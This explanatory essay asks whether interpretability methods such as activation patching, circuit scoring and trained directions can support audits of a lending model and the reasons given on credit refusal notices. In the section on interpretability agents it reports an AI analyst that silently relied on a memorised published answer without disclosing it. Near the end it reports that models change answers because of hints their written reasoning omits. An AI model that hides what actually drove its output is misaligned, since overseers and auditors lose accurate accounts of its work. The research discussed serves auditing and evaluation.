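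The reply works for an engineer who wants to predict or repair a model. It works less well for a regulator if one auditor reports that the model compares the applicants' sexes and another reports that it doesn't. The definite measure of how well an explanation fits that Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for would not settle the disagreement, because all 85 XOR circuits fit perfectly. Hanna and colleagues expect that a circuit would be relatively unique if it also had to include every component that matters, but they found completeness hard to test. Auditors can avoid much of the problem by reporting effects rather than algorithms, because the effect of one exact patch on one pair of prompts is a single number, whichever account of the network is right.

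### Scoring a circuit

If two auditors submit different circuits, which one is better can depend on how the regulator scores them. Miller and colleagues list six choices behind any score: how finely to divide the model, whether to remove components, connections or whole paths, what to replace them with, which token positions to change, whether to destroy or restore the behaviour, and whether to intervene on the circuit or everything outside it. The options they list allow 384 combinations, though not all make sense. The seven earlier studies they reviewed each used a different combination.

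The scores can be hard to interpret. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a score of 1 means that a circuit matches the full model. One circuit in Pythia-70M scored 3.48 because its logit difference was more than three times the model's, while one in a Gemma model scored 0.07.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replace the single score with three pass-or-fail tests:

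- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half the prompts.
- **Independence:** after removal of the circuit, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a random connection that the researchers have added to it.

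| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built into models by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (completing code documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The indirect object circuit failed Shi and colleagues' minimality test, although all 26 of its heads had passed the original study's version. In the original, a head passed if it ever mattered, while Shi and colleagues tested connections and compared them with random ones. They also found that the circuits were far from random parts of the model, so failing these strict tests doesn't make a circuit worthless.

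A regulator should also be careful about a pass. Each test assumes that the circuit is ideal unless there is strong evidence against it, so a lender could make passing easier by testing on fewer prompts. Suppose a circuit outscores the model on 70 per cent of prompts, and the regulator tolerates anything from 40 to 60 per cent. With 200 prompts, this is strong evidence that the true rate is outside the tolerated range, and the circuit fails, but with only 20 prompts the circuit passes because chance could easily explain the same percentage.

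The benchmark *MIB* compares methods rather than individual circuits, using four tasks and five models. It measures how well a method's circuits reproduce the model's behaviour at many circuit sizes and takes the area under that curve, so the score doesn't depend on one favourable choice of size. Attribution patching, related methods, and methods that learn which components to keep did best at finding circuits. In a separate test of finding where a model stores a particular variable, sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons.

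Researchers later entered new methods in a competition based on the benchmark. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked particularly well for finding circuits. These techniques fit the evidence on resampling, and an auditor could adopt them now. Methods with non-linear steps substantially improved the search for variables, but this result deserves more caution because Sutter and colleagues had shown that a flexible non-linear search can find an algorithm even in a network with random weights.

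### Human and AI analysts

Researchers have begun to use AI agents to work out what each component does after it has been found. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model that newer ones have since surpassed, and gave it circuits from six published analyses. For each component, the agent proposed hypotheses and tested them with the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns, making about 14 tool calls. A second step grouped components with similar roles.

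The agent's descriptions often matched the published ones, according to another language model used as a judge. But a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and couldn't run its own experiments did about as well, so the researchers looked more closely at what the matches meant.

Sometimes the published answer was doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support that label. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. A second auditor who rejected the label would lose marks, perhaps unfairly, for disagreeing with the first.

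Claude had also memorised the best-known circuit, the one for indirect objects. When the researchers asked about it without giving any results, Claude listed the heads and their roles, though it put head 2.2 in two groups. During the analysis, it never mentioned that it recognised the task. For a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, it could guess an explanation close to the published one. A bank's private model has no published circuit to remember, but an agent could still guess, for example by writing that a head "detects gender" without much evidence because the prompts are about men and women.

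Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled results into the real ones to test whether the agent was relying on memory. Its accuracy on the indirect object task fell sharply once more than 70 per cent of the results were scrambled, so it wasn't relying on memory alone. At lower levels its accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because the pattern was still detectable or because the agent had already memorised the answer.

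They also propose a check that needs no expert answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They swapped the query and key matrices, which control where a head reads from, separately from the value and output matrices. They then gave each grouping a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when heads are closer to others in their own group than to heads in other groups.

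On five tasks, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, while random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's averages were in between, from −0.13 to 0.07. Its results varied a lot from run to run. On an acronym-completion task, it averaged −0.02, but its best run scored 0.30, higher than the experts' 0.16. An auditor who ran the agent once could therefore get either a good grouping or a poor one. The researchers supplied the circuits, so these differences don't include any disagreement about which components to study.

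### Repeatability figures for an audit

An audit of the loan model could publish the following figures with its findings (the results are invented):

| Figure | How to obtain it | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the fast estimates | Exact patching of the 50 components with the largest estimates and 50 others chosen at random | 12 per cent of the range of exact effects |
| Largest effect the search could have missed | Exact patching of random groups of the remaining components | Below 0.05, with 95 per cent confidence |
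| Overlap between samples | The whole search repeated on 100 bootstrap samples of applications | 0.62 on average |
| How often each head appears | A count across the same 100 searches | Head 10.2 in 97, head 10.6 in 41 |
| Overlap between settings | The search repeated with other defensible metrics, replacements and cut-offs | 0.15 to 0.80 |
| Overlap between auditors | A second auditor starts from the model and the question, without seeing the first report | 6 shared heads out of 11 named by either, or 0.55 |
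| Effect on the other auditor's prompts | Exact patching of head 10.2 on prompts that the second auditor wrote | A fall of 0.2, compared with 0.3 on the original prompts |
| Scrambled-results check, if an AI agent wrote the descriptions | The agent repeats its analysis with scrambled measurements | Same description for 1 head in 10 |

The average overlap of 0.62 is below the suggested minimum of 0.8, so the auditor should not present the whole circuit as stable. There are stronger grounds for calling head 10.2 stable, because it appeared in almost every search and still had an effect on prompts that someone else had written. Head 10.6 appeared in fewer than half the searches, so a second auditor could reasonably leave it out.

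## Can a component be turned into a reason for a decision?

Even if every auditor found head 10.2, a lender could not give it as the reason on a refusal notice. US credit law requires facts about the applicant, such as a low income, while a patching score describes part of a model. An auditor could try to connect the two by patching the words that state each fact, by patching a direction that represents a named concept, or by training a model to describe patching results in words.

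### Patching the words that state a fact

The loan prompt gives the man a credit score of 600 and the woman a score of 800, and the corrupted version swaps them. Suppose each score is one token. An auditor copies the clean residual stream into the corrupted run, one position and one layer at a time, and measures recovery (the results are invented):

| Where the patch enters | Man's score | Woman's score | Other words | Last position |
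|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 0 | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Before layer 5 | 20% | 25% | 35% | 10% |
| Before layer 10 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 95% |

The first row could support a reason for the decision. Before layer 0, the residual stream at a position depends only on the token and its place in the prompt, so patching it at the woman's score is the same as typing 800 instead of 600. But the auditor could have run that test by editing the prompt, without access to the model's activations.

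By layer 5, attention heads have copied some of the information to other positions, and by layer 10 nearly all of it is at the last position. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call the stream at the last position a full bottleneck for the computation there, because the model adds every update to it. A late patch at that position therefore replaces everything the model has gathered about one applicant with what it has gathered about the other. If the two prompts also differed in income, the 95 per cent would cover income and credit score together. The auditor can separate them only by using prompts that differ in one fact, and then the choice of prompts, rather than the position of the patch, identifies the fact.

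Some reasons also have no position of their own in the text. An application may state income and debts but not the ratio between them, which the model has to work out. Similarly, in the indirect object task, the model has to work out whether the repeated name came first or second. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, looked for a direction in GPT-2 Small that carries this fact. Swapping the direction they found at the last position after layer 8 gave the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time. When they searched all 16 earlier positions together, one layer before, the rate was 3 per cent.

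### Patching a named direction

If the last position mixes many facts, an auditor can try to swap just one of them. For a direction $v$ of length one, the patch is

$$h' = h + \big(v\cdot h_{\text{source}} - v\cdot h\big)\,v$$

where $h$ is the activation in the current run and $h_{\text{source}}$ is the activation from the other prompt. Everything at right angles to $v$ stays the same. If $v$ carried income and nothing else, a change in the answer would be evidence that income mattered.

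A sparse autoencoder supplies thousands of candidate directions, and a language model can label them. For their model of deaths after intensive care, Mu and Chen built software that also attaches a diagnosis code to each concept. The labelling model has to choose from codes that a database search returned, so it can't invent one. Each patient gets a ranked list of concepts with codes, which is closer to a list of reasons than anything attention heads provide.

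A label describes the text that usually activates a latent, so a latent labelled "late payments" might also activate on a sentence saying that there were none. The lender would have to check each reason against the file. A sparse autoencoder also never reconstructs an activation perfectly. Mu and Chen deliberately leave the unexplained remainder in the model to avoid losing useful clinical information, so a prediction can depend on something that no concept on the list covers.

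### The dispute over dormant pathways

Researchers can also train a direction $v$ for a concept they choose. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts $v$ until swapping the activation's component along $v$ between inputs produces the answers the hypothesis predicts. Makelov and colleagues argue that such a direction can produce these answers even if it carries nothing the model uses.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input to its output through three hidden units. Unit 1 copies the input but has no connection to the output. Unit 2 is always zero, though its connection to the output has a weight of 2. Unit 3 copies the input and passes it to the output. An input of 1 gives hidden values of (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5).

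Patching from input 5 into input 1 along an equal mixture of units 1 and 2 changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch uses variation in unit 1, which is disconnected, to activate unit 2, which is normally dormant. It appears to have found where the network stores its input, even though it leaves unit 3 unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues then trained two directions for name order in GPT-2 Small, one inside the MLP of layer 8 and one in the residual stream just after it. They also removed from each direction the part that should not affect later computation. For the MLP, this part can be identified exactly, because the output matrix maps a subspace of at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions to zero. For the residual stream, they removed the part that the query matrices of the three name mover heads map to zero.

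| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The residual stream direction passes every check. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part. Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the original answer.

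Wu and colleagues, some of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They think the finding shows how networks spread information across units, and point out that normal activations also vary in directions that later layers ignore. They apply the test to unit 3 of the small network, which both sides accept as the real route. When they remove its disconnected part, the patch moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, so a genuine direction would fail the test.

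That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a direction of length one, and once the shortened direction is rescaled to that length, it moves the output to 5. The rescaled remainder of the misleading direction does the same, because only one direction in that hidden layer can affect a single output. The test therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in the toy network, whichever version is used.

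Wu and colleagues object to how the GPT-2 evidence was measured. In their view, if a direction switches 4.2 per cent of answers, the search for one has failed. The logit difference can also fall sharply when the probabilities barely change. For example, if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that shifts the odds this far matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues fairly object that such a direction may not work for any other fact.

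The third row of the table matters more to an auditor than the label. If a lender reported the MLP direction as the place where its model uses income, it would be describing a layer whose whole activation could be swapped without moving the decision towards the other answer. Patching the whole component as well is an easy safeguard. Testing heads one at a time can also miss an effect. In Wu and colleagues' results, the attention heads of layer 8 carried name order only in combination.

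In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters to test how easily a search finds them. They made sure the pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt. They could then switch the pathways off and see which patches stopped working. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81 to 100 per cent of the successes of newly trained directions ran mainly through planted pathways, as long as the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual range.

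In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard patches relied on neurons outside their usual range. That supports Wu and colleagues' view that the problem may be uncommon in practice. However, the check for out-of-range neurons caught no more than 2.6 per cent of successes through planted pathways that kept every neuron within its range, so it can't rule out pathways of that kind. It also flagged about 30 per cent of successes in one Qwen2.5-7B task when the researchers barred the search from the most obvious directions.

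Grant and colleagues warned that activations outside the normal range can switch on hidden pathways, so an auditor might want to measure how far each patched activation is from normal ones. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen found that distance to the nearest normal activation was worse than guessing at identifying patches that succeeded through a planted pathway, because those patches tended to be closer to normal than genuine successes. An audit report that treated a short distance as evidence of a genuine success would therefore give false reassurance.

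### Location and editing

An auditor who has found where a model seems to store income might try to confirm the finding by editing the model there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested the assumption behind this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, outputs correctly. For each fact, the researchers used causal tracing to score the layers, then rewrote the fact at different layers with ROME, which makes a small change to one MLP layer's weights.

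The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the tracing result was slightly negatively correlated with how well the edits worked (−0.13).

ROME succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The researchers also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer explained much less of the variation in success there, but tracing still explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to. They also argue that a successful edit at another layer doesn't make the tracing result wrong, because tracing and editing test different things.

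Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction in the MLP, and that the intervention stops working without the disconnected part of that direction. An edit could therefore create a new route to the answer in a layer that never held the fact. Wang and Veitch later found that the best edit at random heads often matched the best edit at chosen ones, which fits this explanation.

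More recent studies find that the relationship depends on the model:

- *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing scores with editing success across layers. The correlation was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, and 0.33 in another, Dream.
- *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studied sign errors in mathematics. Five models all chose the sign late and along a single direction, but the same intervention at those layers worked between 4 and 93 per cent of the time.
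- *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) found that a small trial intervention predicted the effect of a larger one much better than location did.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) offers more support for locating components, provided that researchers choose the right ones. It argues that causal tracing and attribution patching favour components that move a fact into the answer, because these have a large effect on the logit difference. Edits were more robust when they targeted the earlier components that look the fact up. In a lending model, the highest-scoring heads might likewise pass on a conclusion about income that other components had produced.

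### Training a model to describe patching results

The third route is to train a language model to describe patching results in words. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first released in November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues patched Qwen3-8B's activations from prompts such as "Rome is the capital of" into prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and recorded whether the model's answer changed, and to what. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of similar size to predict these results in a sentence.

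In a second task, they added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained the models to predict what Qwen3-8B would answer without the hint.

| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Patching result fully correct | Effect of removing the hint fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

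The trained copy did best on both tasks, which Li and colleagues attribute to privileged access to its own internals. But being similar to the explained model may matter more than being the same model. On the task of describing what Llama-3.1-8B's activations represent, the model itself scored 49.7 out of 100 and the earlier Llama-3-8B scored 49.3, while a 70-billion-parameter version scored at most 33.8.

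A lender could not rely on sentences that are wrong more than a third of the time, and Li and colleagues say that anyone using them for high-stakes purposes must always check them with more rigorous methods. Even if the sentences were always right on the patching task, they would not give a reason for the decision. "Replacing the activation at this word in layers 8 to 15 would change the answer" is a statement about the model. The hint task comes closer, because its equivalent in lending would be "without the late payments, the model would have approved the loan". But the lender can establish that by deleting the late payments and running the model again.

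### When the model reasons in writing first

All three routes become harder to use if the model writes out its reasoning before giving a decision. Suppose it writes several hundred words about an application, concludes that the debts are too high, and then produces "refuse". At the final token, the model may only need to copy its conclusion. Patching there would identify the heads that copy the conclusion but miss the steps that led to it.

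An auditor can see the size of the problem by combining each version of an application with each version of the reasoning (the results are invented):

| Debts in the application | Reasoning written for | Logit of "approve" minus "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| High | High debts | −3.0 |
| Low | High debts | −2.6 |
| High | Low debts | 2.1 |
| Low | Low debts | 2.4 |

Lower debts raise the score by 5.4 in total, but by only 0.4 when the original reasoning text is kept. An auditor who kept that text and patched components at the answer token would be trying to explain only the 0.4, and could report that debts hardly mattered.

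Patching earlier tokens might show how the model arrived at a particular sentence. But two pieces of reasoning rarely have the same length, so their positions don't line up, and if tokens are picked at random, the text differs each time. The auditor may instead have to test inputs and outcomes by changing one fact, having the model write its reasoning again many times, and comparing how often it approves.

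A model's written reasoning can leave out what decided its answer, even though it reads like a list of reasons. Li and colleagues based their hint task on earlier research in which models changed their answers because of a hint and didn't mention it. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6 per cent of cases, but removing it changed the answer in roughly half.

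### What would count as accurate on a refusal notice?

If one of these routes produced a candidate reason, the lender would need to test whether it was faithful. Shanklin and colleagues compare eight published tests and sort them into three families. One family checks whether numerical weights predict how the score changes, another whether the score moves when the stated facts change, and the third whether those facts are enough to keep the score the same. The sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity tests, all among the eight, can contradict one another.

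All eight tests assess an explanation by the model's scores on altered inputs. They don't use the model's internals, so they can't be applied to a finding about head 10.2 until someone translates it into facts about the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues mention a possible rival standard, that an explanation is faithful only if the computation actually runs through it, but the tests they study don't use that standard.

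Shanklin and colleagues mainly examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons on a notice. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses a version of SHAP to divide the difference in score among factors, and names the factors with the largest shares. The reference profile plays the same role as the second prompt in activation patching. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated the method with a strong profile, at the 75th percentile on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues prefer one close to the approval threshold, because the notice should show where the applicant fell short of the standard.

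Joint effects are harder to turn into reasons. In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Share of the difference | Improvement if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
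| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and recent enquiries, but correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the credit-use figure were a mistake, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it. Ranking factors by how much correcting each one alone would help is also incomplete. If a single penalty applied when either of two factors was bad, and both were, fixing one would change nothing, so the ranking would give neither any weight. The AND and OR gates that complicate patching among attention heads also occur among facts about the applicant.

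Regulation B doesn't choose between the two columns, and better access to the model's components would not settle the choice either.

### The reasons for a refusal and the use of a protected trait

A refusal notice gives the factors that drove the decision. Whether the model used the applicant's sex at all is a separate legal question. Suppose an application misses the approval threshold by 2.0 on the logit scale, and that late payments lowered the score by 3.0 and being a woman lowered it by 0.1. Late payments are a principal reason for the refusal and sex is not. But if the model takes 0.1 from every woman's score, it treats applicants differently by sex, and it will refuse some women near the threshold whom it would have approved as men.

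A notice that looks accurate is therefore weak evidence about whether a creditor discriminated. Shanklin and colleagues warn that a creditor could also state an innocuous reason when the real one was a protected trait. The 2026 change to Regulation B left in place both the duty to give reasons and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected trait.

To explain a denial in the notice, the lender needs to compare the applicant with someone who would have barely qualified. To test for discrimination, an examiner instead needs to run paired applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. If the model reasons in writing, it has to generate new reasoning for each version, because sex could influence the text without appearing in it.

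Component evidence fits the second question better, because answering that question doesn't require ranking sex against income or late payments. If the gap between the paired scores shrinks when the information about sex carried by one head is blocked, the examiner has learned something about how the model treats women. A trained direction for sex needs more caution, because Liu and Chen's searches found the wrong route most often on the pronoun task.
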